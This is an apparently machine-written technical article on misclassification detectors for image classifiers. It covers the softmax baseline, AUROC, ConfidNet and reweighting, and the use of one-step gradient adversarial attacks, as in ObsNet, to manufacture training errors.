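# Using adversarial attacks to generate training errors for a misclassification detector

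## Classifiers, their errors and the detectors that look for them

A misclassification detector is a model that estimates whether another model, a classifier, has given the wrong answer on a particular input. Engineers pair one with a classifier whose mistakes could cause harm, such as a network that reads medical scans or spots pedestrians for a car. Training the detector requires examples of the classifier's mistakes, and a good classifier makes few. Adversarial attacks can produce more by altering inputs the classifier gets right until its answer changes. It is not yet known whether a detector trained on these manufactured mistakes will recognise ordinary ones.

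A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of K classes. The network first computes a score z_k(x) for each class k. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The predicted class, f(x), is the class with the largest p_k.

Suppose a classifier takes two measurements of an animal, how upright its ears are (u) and how long its muzzle is (v). Its class scores are z_cat = 2u and z_dog = 2v, so it predicts "cat" whenever u is larger than v. The line u = v is its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. At the point (3, 1), the scores are 6 and 2, and the softmax probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. At (1.1, 1), close to the line, the probability is 55%.

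Now suppose a French bulldog, with its upright ears and flat face, measures (3, 1). The classifier wrongly predicts "cat" at 98%. This is a natural error, meaning a wrong prediction on an unaltered input from the data the classifier is meant for.

A misclassification detector estimates Pr[f(x) ≠ y | x], where y is the true class. This is a probability because the input often doesn't determine the class. If one in five animals measuring (3, 1) is a dog, the correct value at that point is 0.2, although the softmax assigns only 0.02 to "dog".

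A system usually acts on the estimate by setting a threshold, accepting predictions on one side and abstaining on the other. In the examples given in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a car that abstains relies on its other sensors or raises an alarm, and a diagnostic network passes the case to a doctor. The paper also restates Chow's rule, an old result on where to set the threshold. If an accepted error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the best policy is to reject exactly those inputs whose probability of error exceeds c. So if sending a case to a doctor is a twentieth as bad as missing a diagnosis, every case with an error probability above 5% should go to the doctor. A detector that estimates this probability at 1% when it is really 10% will accept all of those cases.

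### Measuring a detector

The table lists a made-up detector's estimates for ten predictions, three of which are wrong.

| Prediction | Estimated probability of error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.70 | right |
| 3 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.40 | right |
| 5 | 0.30 | right |
| 6 | 0.20 | right |
| 7 | 0.15 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.10 | right |
| 9 | 0.05 | right |
| 10 | 0.02 | right |

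With a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags the first four predictions. Recall is the share of errors it flags, here two of three (67%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions it flags, here two of seven (29%). Precision is the share of its flags that are errors, here two of four (50%).

All three numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct prediction. Three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. The error at 0.90 scores above all seven correct predictions, the one at 0.60 above six and the one at 0.15 above three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

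Accuracy is a poor measure of a misclassification detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that when one outcome is far more common than the other, a detector can score well by always guessing it. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.7%, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 98% of the time.

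Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the recall and false-alarm rate from the table stayed the same but only 30 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, the detector would flag 20 errors and about 277 correct predictions, and its precision would drop from 50% to under 7%. AUROC does not reflect this drop. On the digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 97% for a detector whose area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, its precision averaged over all levels of recall) was only 48%.

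AUROC also ignores the size of the estimates. Halving every estimate in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.76. But the average estimate falls from 0.34 to 0.17, while the actual error rate is still 0.30. Anyone who wants to know how often a classifier fails needs estimates that are the right size as well as in the right order.

The practical meaning of a detector's scores depends on the system that uses it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) states that missed errors reduce safety, while false alarms reduce availability, the system's ability to do its task. It adds that the standard metrics count all errors equally. But a car that reads a "stop" sign as "speed limit 30" is in much more danger than one that reads a limit of 30 as 20.

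### The softmax baseline

The simplest detector needs no training. Its score is one minus the highest softmax probability. If the softmax probabilities equalled the true class probabilities, this score would be Pr[f(x) ≠ y | x]. They generally don't, but the score still ranks errors well. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who established it as a baseline, measured AUROCs of 97% on the digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). It is still the standard comparison a decade later. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes it as the canonical baseline and proposes a detector that adds a second signal to it.

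The softmax probability of the predicted class is too high when the prediction is wrong, averaging 86% for the digits, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. The average is higher still for correct predictions, which is why the probability is useful for ranking predictions, but a reader who took it at face value would trust most of the errors.

Part of the reason is the exponential in the softmax formula. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Training makes such gaps common, because widening them keeps lowering the training loss even after the classifier gets every training image right. Training doesn't check whether new images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary will have equally wide gaps.

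The softmax maximum also leaves out a lot of information. In the animal example it depends only on u − v, so the points (3, 1), (4, 2) and (30, 28) all get 98%, although no animal has measurements anything like (30, 28). Shin and Kim make the same point about real networks. Because the softmax maximum is a single number, small changes to the network's internal features affect it along only one direction, and changes at right angles to that direction are missed. In one image network that leaves out 767 of 768 dimensions.

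*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, though they come from one training run on one dataset and are only an illustration. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong, and the softmax baseline detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.923. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident predictions caught 425 of the errors, for a recall of 60%, a precision of 42.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The system would have accepted the other 283 errors.

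Zhu and colleagues tested several methods that lower a classifier's confidence and found that they mostly fail to help a detector and often harm it. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax. For one CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC only from 90.8% to 90.9%, even when they tuned the constant on the test set itself. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, cut the AUROC of the same type of network from 90.1% to 81.4%. It lowered the confidence of correct predictions too, and their confidence values overlapped more with those of the errors than before.

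### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong, usually by an amount that a person would hardly notice. For example, the animal classifier correctly labels a real cat at (1.1, 1). Lowering u by 0.06 and raising v by 0.06 moves the point across the line, and the classifier now labels it "dog". The cat at (1.1, 1) is the seed, the correctly classified input that the attack starts from, and the wrong prediction at (1.04, 1.06) is an attack-made error.

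A white-box attack uses the classifier's weights and gradients. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's loss. The simplest attack in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction it gives. A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs, submitting inputs and using the results to decide what to try next. Security writers often use the two terms more loosely. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of a taxonomy from the US standards institute, applies "white-box" to attackers with full knowledge of a system and "black-box" to those with limited access.

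Attacks also differ in which errors count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts one chosen wrong class. With only two classes, such as cat and dog, there is no difference. With ten classes, an untargeted attack on a picture of a dog can stop when the prediction becomes "cat", "deer" or any other wrong class, but an attack targeting "truck" has to continue until the prediction is "truck".

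### Wrong, altered and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers build detectors for wrong predictions, altered inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. The three tasks overlap, and papers sometimes use one as a stand-in for another, but the correct answer for the same image can differ between tasks.

A classifier can misclassify an unaltered input. In Gogulapati's test, the classifier labelled 67 ordinary pictures of dogs as cats. A misclassification detector should flag all 67, but a detector of altered inputs should pass them.

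A classifier can still classify an altered input correctly. Guerin and colleagues altered the camera images given to a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector still found the pedestrian when the image contained smoke but missed him when it contained sun flare. Milder alterations often don't change the prediction either. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that brightening CIFAR-10 images by 10% changed only 2.8% of the predictions. The size of an alteration is a poor guide to its effect. JPEG compression altered pixel values about half as much as brightening did but changed 21.7% of the predictions.

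Out-of-distribution inputs are different because often none of the available classes is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misclassified.

A method that is good at one of these tasks can be bad at another. Kalita and Singh tested a score that measures how often the predicted class stays the same, and how much the confidence shifts, under six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Its AUROC for finding errors on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.016 lower than the softmax baseline's on fourteen fully trained networks. Its AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was much higher, at 0.83 against the baseline's 0.37. The baseline fell below 0.5 because the attacked images tended to get higher softmax confidence than the clean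 ones.

Out-of-distribution detectors show a similar mismatch. On one CIFAR-10 network, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.1% for finding errors with the softmax baseline, compared with 84.7% for energy and 79.5% for ODIN, two out-of-distribution scores. They explain the gap with an example of two classes whose inputs follow bell curves along a line. Errors gather where the curves overlap, and the best rule for catching them rejects inputs whose most likely class has a low probability. Unfamiliar inputs can also lie far out on either side, where the softmax confidence is high. The best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the familiar data with how common it is outside that data, and this ratio gives little information about which of two familiar classes is correct.

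Detecting attacks and detecting misclassifications require different labels in the training data. Metzen and colleagues trained their detector with the label 0 for every unaltered image and 1 for an attacked copy of it. Their classifier was 91.3% accurate on unaltered test images, so a perfect detector of attacks would still label 0 the roughly 9% of them that the classifier got wrong. A misclassification detector needs the label 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every correct one, whether or not the image has been altered, so an attacked copy that the classifier still gets right is labelled 0.

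## Why a detector that sees few errors underestimates them

Engineers usually get a detector's labels by running the finished classifier over its own training images. Let e be the label, 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and let g(x) be the detector's estimate for image x. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy, averaged over the N training images:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i [e_i log g(x_i) + (1 − e_i) log(1 − g(x_i))]

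For an image that the classifier got wrong, the sum includes −log g(x), which is small when the estimate g(x) is close to 1. For an image that it got right, the sum includes −log(1 − g(x)), which is small when g(x) is close to 0.

If the classifier gets every training image right, every e is 0 and only the −log(1 − g(x)) terms remain, so lowering any estimate lowers the loss. The loss is smallest when the detector predicts "correct" for every image, with an estimate of 0. A detector can reach this minimum without using the image.

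A few errors move the minimum only slightly. The last step of a detector is usually g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(x) − b)), where a(x) depends on the image and b is a constant that training adjusts. The slope of the loss with respect to b is

∂L/∂b = (1/N) Σ_i (g(x_i) − e_i)

At the minimum this slope is zero, so the estimates for the training images add up to the number of errors. Their average therefore equals the training error rate, whatever form a(x) takes.

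A classifier that is 99.9% accurate on 50,000 training images makes 50 errors, so a detector trained on those results gives an average error estimate of 0.1%. If the classifier is 94% accurate on new images, its real error rate is 6%. Over 10,000 new images, the detector's estimates would add up to about 10 errors, but the classifier would make 600. A system that sends a case to a doctor whenever the estimated chance of error is above 5% would send very few.

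The average estimate on new images can differ somewhat from the training average, because some new images lie closer to the decision boundary than most training images do, and the detector may give those a higher estimate. But nothing in the loss pulls the estimates towards 6%, because the training labels contain no information about that number.

Large gaps like this occur in practice. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports a CIFAR-100 classifier with 95.56% accuracy on its training images and 65.96% on held-out ones. The error rates were therefore 4.4% and 34%, so a detector fitted to the training errors would start out with an estimated error rate almost eight times too low for the held-out images.

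### What the training errors leave out

A large network can also memorise 50 misclassified images, giving each an estimate of 1 and every other image an estimate of 0. The average estimate is then exactly 0.1%, as the loss requires, but the detector has learned nothing it can use on new images.

Errors can also be missing from whole regions of the input space. In the animal example, suppose all the training errors are cats and dogs close to the line u = v, and the training set has no French bulldogs. The argument about the slope applies to each group of inputs whose estimates the detector can adjust separately. Around (3, 1) the training set has only correctly classified cats, so the estimate there goes to zero and the detector passes the next bulldog. A thousand more errors close to the line wouldn't change this. According to *HoloDetect* (2019), which deals with wrong entries in tables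 of data, the variety of errors makes their scarcity more of a problem, and resampling the training data does not ensure that the model is trained on different kinds of errors.

Finally, the training errors may differ in kind from later ones. Suppose 25 of the 50,000 training images are mislabeled, and the classifier predicts the correct class for all of them. Those 25 count as errors, and they make up half of the 50 that the detector learns from. Among 10,000 new images, the same rate of mislabeling would produce only five such errors, compared with 600 errors overall, so half of the detector's training errors would be of a kind that is rare in use.

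Removing the bad labels first is hard because most filters have trouble telling a hard image from a mislabelled one. In both cases, the model's prediction differs from the label. In the benchmark in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), filters tended to leave the training data less balanced between classes than before, since they often rated examples from rare classes as less trustworthy. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses rare classes as a stand-in for hard examples and reports that calibrating the model's scores helps to even out these trust ratings between rare and common classes. Without a correction like this, a filter may remove real errors along with the bad labels.

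### A classifier with no errors left

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, encountered this shortage of errors while training a classifier with a second output, a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training they replaced the softmax probabilities p with a blend, p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y, where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A low c therefore moves the prediction toward the true label. To keep the network from always outputting a low c, they added a penalty of −λ log c to the loss. A low c then reduces the total loss mainly on images that the network would otherwise misclassify.

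DeVries and Taylor describe two failures. In one, c drifted towards 1 for every image. The penalty −log c is the cross-entropy loss with every label set to "correct", so this failure resembles that of a detector with no errors to learn from. They dealt with it by adjusting λ throughout training to keep the penalty near a fixed budget.

The other failure appeared when a large network fitted its whole training set. With no misclassified images left, the network began to give low confidence to images that should have been easy. This probably happened because of the budget. When the penalty falls below the budget, λ falls too, until low confidence adds little to the loss even on images the network classifies correctly. So a shortage of errors doesn't always bias estimates in the same direction. Plain cross-entropy gives an estimated error rate that is too low, whereas here confidence was no longer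 related to errors.

Their remedy was aggressive augmentation. They randomly cropped and flipped the training images and masked out random regions, so some images stayed difficult. They evaluated the method on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so their results don't show how much the augmentation would help a misclassification detector. The literature review in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still credits augmentation's success in this field mainly to the synthetic failures it adds to training.

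### Learning from the correct predictions

Corbière and colleagues tried to get more information out of the images that the classifier gets right. Their detector, ConfidNet, is a small network that uses the classifier's internal features to predict p_y(x), the softmax probability that the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet has to predict this probability because the true class is unknown in use. It is trained with the squared difference between its output and p_y(x) as the loss. If p_y(x) is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the classifier is correct. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the classifier is wrong. Between these values, the classifier can be right or wrong.

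This target eases the shortage because it is continuous. With labels of 0 and 1, a dog that the classifier gets right with 55% confidence has the same label as one it gets right with 99.9% confidence. ConfidNet's targets for them are 0.55 and 0.999, so the 49,950 correct predictions in the example also help show which images the classifier nearly got wrong.

When a prediction is correct, the true class is the predicted class, so ConfidNet's target is the highest softmax probability, the same score the softmax baseline uses. In the example, the target would differ from the baseline only on the 50 misclassified images out of 50,000, which limits how much it can add. Any improvement over the baseline has to come from those 50 images, from augmented copies that the classifier gets wrong, or from the way the second network smooths the target.

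ConfidNet improved on the baseline in all six experiments that Corbière and colleagues ran. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, as a percentage. The last column is for a ConfidNet trained on held-out images.

| Data and classifier | Softmax baseline | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
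| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| House numbers | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Road scenes, classified pixel by pixel | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

The gains in AUROC were smaller, for example from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) repeated the main comparison over five runs and again found ConfidNet ahead on precision and recall in every setting.

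Another comparison supports the explanation about graded targets. Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on the true-class probability divided by the highest probability. This ratio is 1 for every correct prediction, so it does not grade them. On CIFAR-10, where errors are few, the score fell from 49.9% to 48.8%. On the road scenes, where every pixel is a training example and errors are plentiful, it rose from 50.5% to 51.4%. Both differences are small, but their directions are consistent with the explanation.

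A detector trained with cross-entropy on ordinary labels of 0 and 1 scored 48.0% on CIFAR-10, below ConfidNet's 49.9% but above the softmax baseline's 45.4%. A detector trained on few errors can therefore rank predictions usefully even if its estimates are far too low.

ConfidNet itself also ranks predictions well but underestimates how likely they are to be wrong. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) measured AUROCs of 98.8% on the digits and 92.1% on CIFAR-10, yet ConfidNet didn't give a single error a confidence below 0.1, their cut-off for calling a prediction wrong. That cut-off is strict, since an error can have a true-class probability of up to 0.5. In *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021) attribute the underestimation to the large majority of correct predictions, which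 lowers both the average and the spread of the estimated uncertainty.

Luo and colleagues got a much worse result with cross-entropy on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. One of their classifiers got 16% of the validation images wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, its detector flagged 0.02% of those errors, and the detector's AUROC was 51.6%, barely better than random.

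The scarcity of errors is probably only part of the explanation. A weaker classifier got 31% of the validation images wrong, and its detector did no better, with an AUROC of 51.2%. Luo and colleagues also blame the variety of the images, which makes right and wrong predictions hard to tell apart, and they trained each detector for only one pass through the data. When they kept the same training images and errors but replaced cross-entropy with their own loss, which pushes the scores of errors and correct predictions apart, the detector for the stronger classifier improved. It flagged 38% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 12%, and its AUROC rose to 73.7%.

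### Held-out images

The obvious way to correct the underestimate is to train the detector on images that the classifier didn't train on. If engineers hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 images and the classifier is 94% accurate on them, the detector has 300 errors to learn from, and its average estimate will approach the correct 6%. Few of these errors will be due only to wrong labels.

Yet when Corbière and colleagues held out 10% of the training images to train ConfidNet, its scores fell on five of the six tasks, as the table shows. They fell below the softmax baseline on both digit networks and on the house numbers. Corbière and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of errors in the held-out images. At an accuracy above 97%, the 6,000 digit images held out from 60,000 contain fewer than 180 errors, no more than the full training set had provided.

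CIFAR-100 was the exception, with a gain of 0.17 points. Its classifier had a much higher error rate on images it hadn't trained on. At the reported accuracies, it would make about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images and about 1,700 on 5,000 held-out images, so ConfidNet had roughly as many errors to learn from in either case.

These scores measure only ranking, so they don't show whether the held-out images brought the estimates closer to the right size, as the loss argument predicts. An engineer who mainly wants to know how often the classifier fails could reasonably accept a slightly worse ranking in exchange for more accurate estimates.

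However, collecting many errors from held-out data requires a lot of labelled images. At an error rate of 6%, collecting 3,000 errors takes 50,000 labelled images that the classifier never trains on. For a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.9%, it takes more than 330,000. Holding out a larger share of a fixed dataset makes the classifier worse, as Corbière and colleagues note. Even a large held-out set may contain no French bulldogs if they are rare.

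Where errors are common, these difficulties mostly disappear. In one test in *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026), models that estimate the 3D shape of a scene failed on 35% of inputs. A small detector trained on features from a fixed network reached an AUROC of 0.863 on images it was not trained on. Keeping only the 70% of inputs the detector was most confident about cut the failure rate to 18.7%.

Accurate classifiers make few errors for a detector to learn from, so one option is to use a detector that learns very little from them. The detector that Shin and Kim proposed in 2026 measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of known images in each class, and combines this distance with the softmax maximum. It has no trained network of its own. Only a single weight, tuned on validation data, depends on the classifier's errors, and a few hundred errors are much more useful for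 tuning one weight than for training a network.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Engineers can also make the existing errors count for more, either by repeating them in the training data or by multiplying their loss by a weight w. On average the two have the same effect. If the true probability of error at some input is r, the estimate that minimises the weighted loss there is

g = wr / (wr + 1 − r)

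With w = 1, this is r. With w = 64, an r of 0.1% becomes an estimate of 6%, which would correct the average in the example. But choosing that weight, or applying a correction after training, requires knowing that the real error rate is 6%, and that number has to come from held-out data.

The formula also shows why weighting may not improve the ranking. A larger r always gives a larger g, so an ideal detector puts inputs in the same order whatever the weight. Weighting also doesn't help a detector that has memorised the 50 errors, because its estimates already equal the labels and multiplying the loss on those images changes nothing. If the classifier made no training errors, weighting has no effect because the loss has no error terms to multiply.

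The experiments mostly support this. In 2021, Li and colleagues reported gains from a loss that gives less weight to images whose target value is common. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 85.6% for ConfidNet's target to 89.1%, although on the digits it fell from 97.8% to 97.3%. Their 85.6% baseline was well below the 92.1% that Corbière and colleagues had reported, which left more room for improvement. They also retrained the classifier together with the detector at the end, so the two results may not concern the same errors.

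*Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares several remedies on ConfidNet's network. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve for errors, as percentages.

| Training method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet, unchanged | 45.9 | 49.9 |
| With reweighting | 31.7 | 49.8 |
| With resampling | 33.6 | 49.8 |
| With the loss of Li and colleagues | 43.0 | 49.8 |
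| With the method of Qu and colleagues | 47.1 | 50.3 |

Reweighting and resampling barely changed the detector's performance on CIFAR-10 and made it much worse on the digits, where the classifier was over 99% accurate and errors were scarcest. One plausible reason is that weighting a few odd images heavily makes the detector fit their peculiarities.

Qu and colleagues use a more elaborate method to train a detector that doesn't depend on one particular error rate. At each step, the method updates a temporary copy of the detector on one batch of images, then tests the copy on another batch in which the share of correct predictions is chosen at random from 0 to 100%. It then updates the real detector to lower the loss on both batches. Every other step does the same with batches of different visual styles. The gains on these two datasets were small. Corbière's five runs of ConfidNet on the digits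 had a standard deviation of 3.75 points, about three times the improvement in the table.

Weighting worked better in another test by Qu and colleagues, of a detector for networks that estimate depth from a single image. On a set of city street scenes, reweighting raised the detector's AUROC from 0.849 to 0.861, resampling to 0.865, and their own method to 0.933. Depth networks make a prediction at every pixel, so one image can contain thousands of errors, and a weighted loss covers a more varied set of them.

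On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues found that just raising the weight on errors didn't perform as well as they wanted. Setting the weights from the numbers of errors and correct predictions improved the results of cross-entropy on most measures, but AUROC and recall were still lower than with their own loss. Corbière tried weighted versions of the squared-error and cross-entropy losses in preliminary experiments for his thesis, and neither improved ConfidNet. He concluded that the missing errors would have to be made artificially, and suggested adversarial perturbations as one way to do it.

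## The case for making the missing errors with adversarial attacks

Corbière listed this idea under future work and did not test it. He expected attacked images to rebalance the training set. He also suggested blending images, which would give ConfidNet a wider range of true-class probabilities to learn from.

One argument for attacks is that they can produce many errors. If a classifier misclassifies 50 of its 50,000 training images, the other 49,950 can all be used as seeds. A more accurate classifier would make fewer natural errors but leave more seeds to attack. If an attack succeeds on 80% of the 49,950 seeds, the detector gets almost 40,000 errors to train on. Engineers can produce more by attacking the same seed again with a different method or towards a different wrong class.

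The attacked copies also need no new labelling, because each seed already has a label and a small alteration doesn't change what the picture shows. Making 3,000 errors takes at most 3,000 seeds on which the attack works, whereas finding 3,000 natural errors at an error rate of 6% takes 50,000 held-out images. The seeds can also come from the training set.

This only holds while the alteration is small. The cat at (1.1, 1) crosses the line u = v after a change of 0.06 in each measurement, and it is still plainly a cat. A cat at (3, 1) would need a change of more than 1 in each, and by then a person might call it a dog. Attacks therefore need a limit on how far they can move an input.

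An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds also produces errors just past the classifier's decision boundary. The detector then learns from two nearly identical images, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1, and has to base its estimate on the small differences between them. ConfidNet would benefit too, because attacks would supply the low true-class probabilities that its training images rarely have.

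Finally, the method leaves the classifier unchanged, because the attacked images go only into the detector's training set. The classifier keeps its accuracy, and engineers can build a detector for a network that someone else trained.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its errors don't change while the detector is learning about them.
2. Run the classifier on labelled images and choose seeds from those it gets right.
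3. Attack each seed, within a limit on how much the image can change.
4. Run the classifier on the altered images and keep those it now gets wrong.
5. Mix these attack-made errors, labelled 1, with correct predictions, labelled 0, and any natural errors, also labelled 1.
6. Train the detector on the mixture.

In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard kept only the attacked images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. The number of errors this produces depends on the attack. A one-step gradient attack on a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, produced only 1,764 errors, while most of their other sets had between 3,500 and 50,000 images.

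Throwing away the failed attacks means that every altered image in the training set is an error, so the detector can do well just by looking for signs of alteration. Keeping some failed attacks, with the label 0, makes that shortcut less reliable.

The mixture in step 5 also sets the detector's average estimate. A detector trained with cross-entropy on equal numbers of errors and correct predictions will average 50% even if the classifier rarely fails in use, so its estimates need correcting before anyone can read them as probabilities.

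### ObsNet

The fullest test of the idea is several years old. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, used attacks to train a detector called ObsNet for street scenes. ObsNet works with a segmentation network, which classifies every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. For each pixel, ObsNet estimates the probability that this class is wrong:

Obs(x, Seg_r(x)) ≈ Pr[Seg(x) ≠ y]

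Here x is the image, Seg(x) is the predicted class, y is the true class and Seg_r(x) stands for features from the segmentation network's intermediate layers. ObsNet has the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. Only ObsNet's weights change during training. The loss is binary cross-entropy at each pixel, with errors weighted two or three times as heavily as correct predictions.

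The attack alters one region of the training image:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(Seg(x), y)) · Ω(x)

L is the segmentation network's loss and ∇_x L is its gradient with respect to x. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the step. Ω(x) is a mask equal to 1 inside a randomly drawn shape and 0 outside it. This is the one-step attack that Metzen and colleagues used, confined to the shape.

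ObsNet then learns to predict the segmentation network's errors on the altered image. A pixel inside the shape that the network still classifies correctly is labeled 0, so ObsNet can't treat every altered pixel as an error.

Besnier and colleagues chose local attacks because they wanted ObsNet to find out-of-distribution objects, which usually take up one part of a scene. The network misclassifies every pixel of such an object because none of its classes is right. They also argued that attacks produce inputs just beyond the boundaries of the predicted classes, far from the training data, where unknown objects would also lie.

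They tested ObsNet on three datasets:

- CamVid OOD has 367 training images and 233 test images. Besnier and colleagues pasted an animal, from one of 19 species, into each test image.
- StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator. It has 5,125 training images and 1,500 test images, with 250 kinds of unusual object, including helicopters and dinosaurs.
- BDD Anomaly consists of real photographs, 6,688 for training and 361 for testing. The unknown objects are motorcycles and trains, and the training set has no images that contain them.

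The table compares ObsNet trained with and without attacks. The false-alarm rate is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of errors, and lower is better. All numbers are percentages.

| Dataset | False alarms, no attacks | False alarms, attacks | AUROC, no attacks | AUROC, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | 54.2 | 44.6 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| StreetHazards | 50.1 | 44.7 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
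| BDD Anomaly | 62.4 | 60.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

The attacks helped on all three datasets, but least on BDD Anomaly, the only one with real unknown objects photographed in real streets.

On the first two datasets, training with attacks lowered ObsNet's false-alarm rate from above that of its strongest rival, MC Dropout, to below it. MC Dropout runs the segmentation network 50 times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. Its false-alarm rates were 49.3% on CamVid OOD and 45.7% on StreetHazards. ObsNet was also 21 times faster. On BDD Anomaly, ObsNet tied with an ensemble of three networks at 60.3%.

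Attacks may still be second best to real examples of unknown objects. Besnier and colleagues' code page lists results for methods that find unexpected objects on roads. ObsNet's area under the precision-recall curve is 75%, compared with 28% for the softmax baseline, and is far higher than that of any other method trained without out-of-distribution images. Of the four methods trained on such images, two scored higher than ObsNet, at 78% and 85%, and two scored lower.

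### Which attacks helped

Besnier and colleagues also varied the attacked region. They tested each region with two versions of the attack, one that lowers the probability of the predicted class and one that raises the probability of a randomly chosen other class. The table gives the false-alarm rates on CamVid OOD, again as percentages at 95% recall.

| Attacked region | Lowering the predicted class | Raising another class |
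|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| All pixels | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Scattered pixels | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| Pixels of one class | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| A square | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| A random shape | 44.6 | 44.6 |

A shortage of errors seems not to have been ObsNet's only problem. Attacking all the pixels can cause errors anywhere in the image, but it lowered the false-alarm rate by only one or two points. Attacking scattered pixels did not improve the rate in one version and raised it by seven points in the other. Attacking connected regions lowered it by seven to ten points.

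So most of the gain seems to come from where the errors are. The pasted animals and the regions altered by a local attack are both compact patches that don't match their surroundings. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so its detector may not get a similar benefit. AUROC varied much less, from 89.1% without attacks to 90.9% with the best one, and the smaller gaps between shapes could be due to chance.

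The best step size on CamVid OOD was 0.02, and Besnier and colleagues report that ObsNet still performed reasonably with much larger steps. They compared the step sizes on CamVid OOD itself, so the 44.6% may be slightly optimistic. They used a step of 0.001 for the other two datasets.

The attacks improved ObsNet's ranking of the pixels but made its estimates less accurate. Besnier and colleagues measured this with the adaptive calibration error, which compares a detector's estimates with how often the predictions are right or wrong. On CamVid OOD, the error rose from 0.396 without attacks to 0.446 with random-shape attacks, probably because the attacks increased the share of errors in the training data, which pushes the estimates up. ObsNet still did better than the softmax baseline, which scored 0.510, but worse than temperature scaling, which scored 0.356 and barely changes the ranking.

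ObsNet's architecture mattered more than the attacks. Without attacks, removing the segmentation network's intermediate features raised the false-alarm rate from 54.2% to 81.3%. Replacing ObsNet with a small network similar to ConfidNet raised it to 60.3%.

### From unknown objects to ordinary errors

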